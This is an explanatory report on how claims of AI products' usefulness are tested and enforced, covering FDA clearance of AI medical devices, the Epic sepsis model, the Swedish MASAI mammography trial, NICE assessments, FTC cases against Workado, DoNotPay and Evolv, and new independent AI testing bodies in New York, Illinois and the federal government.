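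Even within weather forecasting, a model's record on one task may not carry over to another. The GFS had its worst hurricane season in more than two decades in 2025, according to Local 10. The following February, it consistently predicted a major snowstorm for New York while the AI models' forecasts were less certain, as Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC’s Blizzard* (2026) reports. Many forecasters hesitated to believe the GFS forecast, partly because of the model's past performance, but the city got its biggest snowstorm in a decade.

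## Medical AI and the evidence regulators require

A hospital that installs software to find tumours may wait years to learn whether its patients live longer. Patients can't check such products themselves, so governments regulate many of them before they go on sale. Medicine therefore has the most developed system for independently judging claims of benefit. But for most AI devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires less than proof that patients do better.

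### What FDA clearance shows

Medical devices reach the US market by three main routes. Makers of the riskiest devices must provide clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness, a process called *premarket approval*. The maker of a new kind of device can use the *De Novo* route, which also requires it to show that the device is safe and effective. Most AI devices take the third route, *510(k) clearance*, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This doesn't require a trial with patients. A company might run its program on stored scans and show that it marks the same abnormalities as an older program.

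The older program may have entered the market the same way. A long series of devices can therefore begin with one that nobody tested for its effect on patients, even if each program finds abnormalities a little better than the last.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025:

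| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

The list keeps growing. It had 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

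The count of 34 is probably too low. The researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries of its clearance decisions, which are unlikely to include, for example, a trial that a university starts two years later. They also did not search systematically for unregistered studies. An earlier count, which MedTech Dive reported in 2024, found 22 devices that had been through randomized trials.

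Most makers test their devices, but usually for accuracy and often on old data. RAPS (2025), an association of regulatory specialists, describes a study of 903 AI devices, of which 55.9% had a completed clinical performance study. In almost a quarter of the submissions, the maker said no such study had been done. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* covers a smaller group of devices and gives a similar share. Makers reported no clinical testing for 22.8% of these devices and relied on retrospective analysis, which uses data from patients already treated, for 68.6%.

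Whether this is a problem depends on what the device does. If a program measures the chambers of the heart on a scan, which a technician used to do by hand, a buyer may only need to know how accurate it is and how much time it saves. But accuracy is weak evidence of benefit when a program decides whose scan a radiologist reads first, as the LungIMPACT trial showed. Abulibdeh's team also defined patient outcomes strictly, and would probably have classed time to diagnosis, one of LungIMPACT's main outcomes, as a measure of process. They didn't compare AI with other medical devices, so their figures can't show that the FDA is more lenient with AI.

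Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 registered trials. Cochrane found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices favour the product more often than other studies, so even the little trial evidence there is may be somewhat too positive.

### Looser rules in 2026

Some medical software needs no clearance. In 2016 Congress exempted certain programs that help doctors and nurses make decisions. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a program that analyses medical images or signals can't qualify for the exemption. A program must also let users review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

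The FDA published its interpretation of the exemption in 2022. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, said it added conditions that the law didn't contain, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency replaced that interpretation on 6 January 2026. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, software is now probably exempt if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options and makes its reasoning clear, but is likely to be regulated if it interprets images, issues urgent instructions or hides its logic.

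The change, together with new guidance on wellness products, allows more products onto the market without FDA review, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026). The next day the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

About 78% of the authorised AI devices are for radiology, so the looser rules will affect few of them. The rules matter more for software that reads a patient's notes and suggests a treatment. The maker of an exempt product doesn't even have to show that the product is equivalent to an older one, and the main safeguard is the doctor who checks its reasoning. A doctor may well notice a recommendation that makes no sense, but one with 30 patients to see may stop checking. Even when each recommendation looks sensible, checking them one at a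 time can't show whether patients do better overall.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals often install prediction software without testing it on their own patients. The best-known example is a sepsis model that Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released in 2018. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. The model gave each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

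Researchers usually judge such a model by its *area under the curve* (AUC). The curve plots the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of other patients falsely flagged, at every possible alert threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. If two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and three without it score 6, 3 and 2, the patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

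Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, tested the model on patients there and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Alerts for a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18% of sepsis cases, so the model caught less than twice as many as chance would. If 70 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, staff would have received alerts about 180 patients, only about 23 of whom had it.

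Epic may have reported its results accurately. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists several likely reasons for the difference. The model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise after the doctor had noticed the problem, and a test might still count this as a successful prediction. Epic had also compared its predictions with records that were not based on clinical signs of sepsis. Finally, a model can work well at the hospitals where its developer tests it and badly elsewhere.

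The systematic review supported Michigan's result. It combined three outside studies, covering 922,754 cases, and got an AUC of 0.65. But results varied widely, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital therefore couldn't have relied on either Michigan's figure or Epic's.

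In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different statistical method and which each hospital can adjust with its own past data. The company reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues then tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases in each:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
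| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the results supported the developer's figures. The new version also outperformed the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. But most alerts are still false, and the right threshold differs so much between sites that Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used Emory's.

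Even these figures exclude some patients. Epic advises against using the score in the first hour if no blood count is available, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients already met the criteria by then. If those patients are included, the model would have given a usable warning in about 42% of cases. The low figure is partly unavoidable, since nobody can give much warning of sepsis that occurs within an hour of arrival.

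The measured accuracy may also be slightly too high, because an alert might prompt staff to order cultures and give antibiotics, and the researchers counted patients who received both as having a suspected infection. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the hospitals switched models, which suggests that this effect was small. The study was not designed to test whether the alerts reduced deaths.

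By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three after Epic released a better model, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported breast cancer screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

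The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings after a mammogram that seemed normal. These cancers tend to be more aggressive. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the results:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
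| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse, and decided in advance to accept it if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. It passed by a small margin. Ruling out a large increase is a sensible test for a method that saves work. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% in the interim results. Double reading for 53,000 women takes about 106,000 readings, so a 44% cut spares radiologists roughly 47,000.

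The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. But the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings (82 versus 93). Some of the other additional cancers found with AI may be ones that the next screening would have caught. Others might never have caused harm, and treating them would have hurt the women without benefiting them. Sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4% if all 76 had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93.

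Some evidence suggests that much of the gain is real. Lund University describes the extra cancers as mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, the kind screening is meant to find early. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), though the researchers present this comparison as descriptive only. They would have to follow the women for many more years to find out whether fewer in the AI group die.

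Kristina Lång of Lund University, who is also a consultant at a mammography unit in Malmö, led the trial. The Swedish Cancer Society, Sweden's regional cancer centres and government research funds paid for it. None of these funders sells the software, and such independent funding is rare among the trials of AI devices that Abulibdeh's team found.

The software could save work in Sweden because it replaced a second reading that radiologists were already doing. It could save much less in a country where only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

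### How NICE judges value

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether an AI product is worth its price, which neither FDA review nor the Swedish trial establishes. NICE is a public body that advises the health service on which treatments and technologies to use, and it considers costs as well as clinical effects.

Chest X-ray software shows why costs matter. LungIMPACT mentions a Scottish hospital service where introducing such software, along with extra staff and other changes, raised costs by £3.59 per X-ray. GPs and other primary care staff in England request about 2.2 million chest X-rays a year. If costs rose by the same amount for each, the health service would pay about £8 million more a year, and someone would have to decide whether the benefit justified the expense.

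Many digital products come to NICE before anyone has collected good evidence. Since 2022 it has had a faster process for them, originally called early value assessment. *NICE's early value assessment* (Lovell, Barnish and colleagues, 2025) describes the process, which takes about six months. Outside academics, sometimes including the paper's own authors, review the evidence and usually build a simple economic model. A committee then rejects the product, limits it to research, or allows its use while the company gathers more evidence. According to NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, the committee considers whether a product has "plausible potential" to meet a need and offer value for money, which is a much lower standard than proof.

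DERM, an AI system that assesses skin lesions for cancer, is one product with a conditional recommendation. Hospitals may use it for three years while its maker, Skin Analytics, confirms its clinical and cost effectiveness, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. During that time, a healthcare professional must also review the lesions of people with black or brown skin. The company must report to NICE every year, and NICE can withdraw its guidance if the evidence doesn't arrive. NICE will not recommend routine use unless the company fills the essential gaps in the evidence, according to its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*.

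Lovell and colleagues doubt that these conditions are strict enough. There are no agreed quality standards for the data, and a company that collects poor data faces no clear penalty except a greater risk of rejection later. Similar agreements for drugs have often failed to produce the promised evidence. If NICE withdraws a product, a hospital can't recover what it spent on training and installation, and it may have to spend more to remove the product. After three years, hospitals may therefore find it easier to keep a mediocre tool.

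NICE was stricter with chest X-ray software. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) restricted the products to research, including qXR, the program in LungIMPACT. Hospitals already using them could continue only as part of an evaluation and without money from the core health budget. NICE had found no evidence on clinicians' accuracy when using the software for patients referred by their GPs. It asked for studies of accuracy, costs, and the time to a CT scan and diagnosis. Three months earlier, the government had announced a £21 million fund for AI in diagnosis, with chest X-rays among its priorities.

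NICE named LungIMPACT as the only study that might answer the important clinical questions. Two and a half years later, after the trial had found no faster diagnosis, Woznitza and colleagues advised hospitals in this setting not to use the software to reorder the queue. In an earlier study by members of the same team, radiographers read each X-ray immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day, which cut the typical time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32 without any AI. NICE's caution therefore spared the health service from paying for reordering that did not speed up diagnosis, though the questions about accuracy and cost remain partly open.

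It is hard to say how strict NICE is in general. *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, by Harmala, Unwin and colleagues, who work at NICE, counts 27 published evaluations of AI and other digital products, 23 of which allow early or routine use of at least some of the products. *Health Technologies Using Artificial Intelligence*, by Leonard, Warttig and Gildea, looks only at AI and finds that 10 of 16 recommendations restricted use to research. Part of the difference may be that the first paper included therapy apps and websites, and counted an evaluation as favourable even if only one of its products passed.

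NICE's approach covers only medical technologies, so the same health service could buy Copilot on the strength of users' own estimates.

### Software that changes faster than trials

Developers object that trials like these take too long for software they update often. The Swedish researchers enrolled their first women in April 2021 and published the main result in January 2026. LungIMPACT took less than three years, but its researchers had to keep the software unchanged throughout.

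Trials of rare outcomes also have to be large. The LungIMPACT team calculated that it needed 265 lung cancer patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a ten-day improvement. Only about 0.6% of the people X-rayed would have lung cancer, so the trial needed roughly 100,000 X-rays. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that makers run trials with at least 2,000 patients after clearance. That would be a great improvement for many devices, but at the Swedish rates, 2,000 women would have had only three or four interval cancers in total. A small company could not easily pay for a trial fifty times as large, and insurers often cover cleared devices even without evidence that patients benefit.

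The FDA handles frequent updates through the *predetermined change control plan*. It issued its final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. A company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the agency reviews the plan along with the device. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the company can then release those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan exactly. For example, a company might plan to retrain its program every year on scans from new hospitals, and to release each new version only if it finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed test set.

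Such a plan makes updates faster while still limiting what companies can change. But few companies seem to use one so far, according to research quoted in IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI medical device authorization pathways*. A plan also can't supply evidence that was missing at the start. If nobody knows whether the first version helped patients, they still won't know whether an update that performs equally well does.

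The other common answer is to monitor devices after release. The FDA already collects reports of malfunctions and injuries. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life, including monitoring. MedTech Dive reports that the head of the agency's device centre planned to issue a final version. The agency also intends to develop ways to evaluate performance in ordinary use, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

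Monitoring can catch a device that breaks or becomes less accurate. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study of 950 AI devices in which 6% were linked to recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. But monitoring has no comparison group. If deaths from sepsis fall after a hospital installs an alert, the cause might be the alert, a new antibiotic policy or a mild winter.

Much of what a trial shows doesn't depend on the software version, which also weakens the objection about speed. LungIMPACT's software had already flagged the great majority of the X-rays from people with cancer, so a more accurate version would probably not have led to faster diagnosis either. The Swedish trial tested a way of dividing work between software and radiologists. If a new version is at least as accurate on stored mammograms, it is reasonable to expect similar results without running another five-year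 trial, unless radiologists trust it so much that they look less carefully.

Hospitals could also make trials cheaper by building them into normal care. LungIMPACT randomized days instead of patients, used data from existing records and did not need individual consent. A hospital with a new version of its sepsis model could similarly use the old version in some randomly chosen weeks and the new version in the others, then compare how soon patients got treatment. If several hospitals did this together, they could learn within months whether the update was an improvement. The developer would only need to keep both versions running.

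## Enforcement against false claims about AI products

Medical devices usually need clearance, but a company can sell an office assistant or a text detector without showing any regulator that it works. In the United States, the company needs evidence before it makes a specific claim in an advertisement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which brought the case against IntelliVision's face recognition claims, can demand that evidence and act if it is missing. Governments therefore already judge some claims about usefulness, though only after the product is on sale and mostly without testing it themselves.

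### What a seller must have before it advertises

The rule against unsupported advertising claims is much older than today's AI products. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) reaffirmed that advertisers must have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim, including an implied one, before they publish it. An advertiser without that basis breaks the law even if the claim later turns out to be true, although the FTC may then decide not to bring a case.

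The FTC therefore doesn't have to prove that an assistant fails to save half an hour a day, only that the seller had no good reason to claim that it saves that much. This makes enforcement much cheaper, because disproving the claim could take a trial like the benefits agency's, at about £250,000.

An advertiser that cites evidence, for example by writing "tests prove", must have at least that evidence. In other cases, the FTC weighs the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts consider reasonable. A claim that software shortens emails would probably need less support than a claim that a scanner finds guns. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires scientific evidence for health and safety claims.

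Recent FTC orders define "competent and reliable evidence" as tests, studies or other expert evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The definition doesn't mention independence, so a developer's own trial can qualify. It also doesn't specify whether a claim that a product saves time needs a randomized trial or only a survey. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for AI performance claims were still developing.

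Companies need no evidence for *puffery*, which ANA (2024), the US advertisers' association, describes as obvious exaggeration and other claims that nobody can measure. "The assistant you'll love" is puffery, "cuts email time by 30%" is an objective claim, and "boosts productivity" falls somewhere between them. A company can reduce its legal risk by replacing a number with a slogan, but buyers then learn even less.

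### Workado's text detector

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that it advertised as 98.3% accurate at detecting whether a person or an AI model had written a text. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built nor tested the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday text, including text from AI models that the students had not used.

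The students had also published the test results that the FTC used against Workado, so the company could have discovered the problem by reading the rest of the results. The 98.3% accuracy was for academic text. On a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The FTC then simplified those results. Its press release gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text, and an FTC official said that the tool did no better than a coin toss, as CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* reports. But 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. If the 74.5% came from the same test and half the texts were human, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, because the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5, while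 a coin toss would have mislabeled half of them as AI-written. The advertised 98.3% was still far too high, but a teacher worried about false accusations would want to know the tool's accuracy on human texts as well as on AI-written ones.

Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The final order of August 2025, also titled *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, bans it from making accuracy claims without evidence and requires it to tell subscribers about the settlement. The order requires no payment. Workado must keep detailed records of its tests, including how it kept training data out of them and why the test data suit the way customers use the product. It must also keep any test results that contradict its claims.

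Customers won't necessarily see any of these records. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a requirement to post a statement about the evidence on the product's web page, but the final order has no such provision. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, praised the case and asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to outside testers. The FTC agreed that independent tests could serve as evidence but declined to require them because it thought the order was adequate as it was.

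### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay charged members $36 every two months for a service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The company promised that the service would draft legal letters and contracts, prepare small court claims, and check a business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an email address.

In its complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay's employees had never tested the quality of most of the legal documents, and that the company had hired no lawyers to do so. A member who wanted to sue over an assault could describe it to the chatbot only in a short phrase, and received a half-page letter demanding money. The website also displayed praise that seemed to come from the Los Angeles Times but was from a high-school student's opinion piece.

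The FTC based its case on how the service worked, complaints from users and the lack of testing. The FTC's complaint doesn't mention any test of the documents' quality, such as having lawyers grade a sample. The rule made such a test unnecessary, so the case did not establish how often the documents were good enough to use.

A final order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 (FTC, 2025). The payment is about what 900 members would have paid in a year at the price in the complaint. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, had asked for compulsory audits, but the FTC replied that the ban on unsupported claims was sufficient.

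### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv advertised that the scanners it sells to schools, hospitals and stadiums used AI to detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The FTC alleged in November 2024 that a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. When the school made its scanners more sensitive, the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of the pupils without weapons set off an alarm, a school with 1,000 pupils would have to check about 500 every morning, so it would still need many of the staff the scanners were supposed to replace.

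Evolv supported its claims with a 2021 stadium test of its scanner by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, based at the University of Southern Mississippi. It called this validation by a "fully independent third party". Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, summarised the allegations about the test in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). Evolv had allegedly helped to design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences. If the allegations are true, buyers could not have known from the word "independent" that Evolv had influenced both the test's design and its report.

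Outsiders had found the weaknesses long before the FTC acted. According to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*, the public version of the report had 25 pages, but Evolv withheld a 52-page version showing that the scanner had detected only 58% of knives. The university mistakenly released the longer version to IPVM, a company that analyses security products, which published it in 2022. The BBC reported on the tests that year and later found that, contrary to Evolv's claim, the British government had not tested and approved the scanners.

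The court order of December 2024, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded schools that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more, or had added more after at least 45 days of use. This was probably because these customers had a chance to judge the product for themselves. But a 30-day trial at a school mostly reveals false alarms, because staff can't count the knives a scanner misses unless they carry test weapons through it.

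Evolv did not have to refund anyone. In 2021 the Supreme Court had ruled that the provision the FTC used allows only orders about present and future conduct. Ferguson thought even the right to cancel was at the edge of the agency's authority. Evolv admitted no wrongdoing. It said the dispute was about past marketing and that the FTC had not challenged the scanners' fundamental effectiveness. Many schools kept the scanners, according to NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action*, and customers reported high satisfaction.

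### Error rates in hospital summaries

State authorities can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading statement by the AI. At least four large Texas hospitals used the product.

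To be 95% confident that its rate was lower than the advertised 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries, Pieces would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If the true rate were exactly 1 per 100,000, the chance of finding none in a sample that size would be about e^(−3), or 5%. At five minutes per summary, the check would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of one person's full-time work. The claim also depends on what counts as severe and on whether the rate is per summary or per statement. With 20 statements in each summary, 1 error per 100,000 statements would be 1 per 5,000 summaries.

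In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found Pieces Technologies' error-rate figures "likely inaccurate", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said its figures were accurate. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor the law firm WilmerHale, which summarised the settlement, mentions a test by the state or gives a corrected rate, so the public still doesn't know the real error rate.

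The agreement carried no fine. For five years, Pieces must either explain what any advertised accuracy figure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Texas gave the company a reason to get an outside test without requiring one. Publishing the method may be more useful to hospitals, though, because they could repeat the calculation on their own summaries.

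### The Rytr reversal

On December 22, 2025, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. In September 2024, the agency had alleged that the assistant's feature for writing testimonials and reviews produced false ones. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reports that the FTC cancelled the order because it concluded that the alleged facts did not break the law and that the order burdened AI innovation without benefiting consumers. Under the AI Action Plan, the FTC had to review all its past orders for such burdens, and this was the first one it set aside as a result. The agency had two members at the time, both Republicans, instead of the usual five, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

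The Rytr case was about how customers might misuse a product, while the other cases were about whether products worked as advertised. The law firm Wiggin and Dana quotes the FTC as promising to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. The FTC also finalized the Workado order in August 2025, a month after the White House released the plan. The substantiation rule therefore seems to have survived the change in policy, although the review also covers the DoNotPay and Evolv orders.

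### Is the threat of enforcement enough?

Governments may not need to test AI products if sellers must already have evidence for their claims. This requirement applies to every advertiser and needs no new agency. A company that expects the FTC to ask for its evidence has a reason to run a proper test before it advertises. On this view, the small number of cases could be a sign that the threat of enforcement works.

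The threat of enforcement did not stop DoNotPay from advertising its service as a robot lawyer. In January 2022 its chief executive promised the State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, to stop using the slogan, but it was still in app stores in November 2023. The FTC did not announce its complaint until September 2024.

A company may also profit from a false claim even if it expects to pay a penalty. If a claim brings in $2 million of extra profit, and the company sees a one-in-ten chance of a case that would cost it $500,000, the expected cost is only $50,000. The cost can be higher for a listed company. Investors were suing Evolv, for example, and the financial regulator was investigating it.

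Enforcement also comes late. The Baltimore school system signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract with Evolv while the FTC was investigating the company's claims, according to Government Technology. By policy, the FTC keeps most such investigations secret until they end, so buyers often can't take them into account. Workado had stopped advertising its accuracy figure by June 2024, ten months before the FTC announced its case against the company.

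None of these companies is among the leading AI developers. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the September 2024 campaign included cases against five companies, among them DoNotPay and Rytr, and three of the cases concerned deceptive business opportunities. One reason may be that small companies make wilder claims. Large companies can also afford lawyers to word their claims carefully, as in OpenAI's claim about the time workers *report* saving. Microsoft can cite the NHS pilot of Copilot, which a regulator might well accept as a reasonable basis even though it relied on users' estimates.

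For a government deciding whether to buy half a million licences, the bigger problem is that a seller can obey the rule without publishing anything. It can keep a good trial in its files, or avoid measurable claims and run no trial. The FTC once publicly demanded evidence from whole industries, but it had stopped by 1984 because the demands were expensive and helped enforcement little more than individual investigations did. Several large companies advertise similar time savings from AI assistants, so such a demand could be worth the cost there if the FTC also published the answers.

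## Who may test, and how independent they are

The FTC mostly judges advertising against evidence that others have produced, so its rule depends on someone running good tests. Governments have begun to decide who may run them. Nearly all the new laws and bodies are about safety, but testing usefulness raises the same questions about who pays the tester, who gives it access and who can stop it from publishing.

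### Self-assessment as the norm

Most official rules still let companies test themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules in places such as the EU, the UK, Japan and Brazil, but not the United States or China, where companies build the most capable models. It identifies 136 provisions on evaluating AI or checking claims about it, drawn from laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Ninety provide for self-assessment and 30 for an independent third party. Some allow either, but at least 60 provide for self-assessment without mentioning an independent third party.

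These figures count provisions, not countries, and Australia alone has 25. Most of the provisions are only advice or proposals. Six are binding, and two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act, require the company that built a model to test it. Even the EU doesn't require the company to use an outside tester.

Governments have set up institutes to do their own testing, but have given them little power. Of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit, and it can't make the companies change anything. This weakness would matter less for tests of usefulness, where the tester needs only the freedom to publish, because a buyer who learns that an assistant saves no time can refuse to buy it.

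Schwab and colleagues studied rules about risk and left out policies on AI's benefits, so their figures can't show how often governments ask for proof of usefulness. Only two of the 136 provisions mention tests of human uplift, both in documents about safety. Governments could easily extend some rules to cover usefulness, though. Japan's guideline for government purchases of generative AI requires checks before release and again after a major model update. A Japanese ministry could probably add a timed trial to those checks without a new law.

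### New York and Illinois

In November 2026 New York launched a testing centre at Binghamton University, part of the state's public university system. It will bring together more than 80 scientists, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), and new state rules on AI safety and transparency take effect in January. Spangler (2026) reports in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* that the centre will test the most advanced AI systems, do research and train safety experts. The governor's office calls the testing "independent".

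The centre will use the computers of Empire AI, a state initiative, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026), so it won't have to borrow a developer's. It can run open-weight models there by itself, but its access to closed models will depend on what developers allow unless the state gives it a right of access.

CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) lists some of the centre's goals, including finding out whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they compromise privacy. These goals concern safety and don't cover claims that a product saves time or money. The state could add tests of usefulness later. Those tests would require workplaces more than computers, and the state has many offices where it could run them.

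In July 2026, Illinois made annual independent audits compulsory for large developers of frontier models from 2028, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law doesn't name a body to decide who meets that standard. The audits cover catastrophic risks, so a model could pass even if it slowed down the offices that use it.

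Other American laws and bills provide for *independent verification organisations*, which are expert testers with an official licence or designation. Kalkar and colleagues compare them:

| Law or proposal | Who faces a test | Who approves the testers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted) | Nobody has to | A state agency | Safety and risk |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted) | Volunteers, in a pilot | A state department | Risks and harms that the state defines |
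| Ohio HB 628 (bill) | Volunteers | The attorney general | Risks that the tester chooses |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | The Commerce Department | Catastrophic risk |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | Frontier models, twice a year | CAISI | Catastrophic risk |

None of them lists benefits among its subjects.

### Is a government tester neutral?

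Under the federal draft, CAISI (now CAISSI) would license testers. Their independence would then depend partly on the centre's own independence, which critics have begun to question.

In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI, which tests the capabilities and security of models, is part of the Commerce Department. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the AP report, some critics fear that the government could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

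The two officials spoke anonymously, but their account fits an earlier one. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cybersecurity chiefs. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

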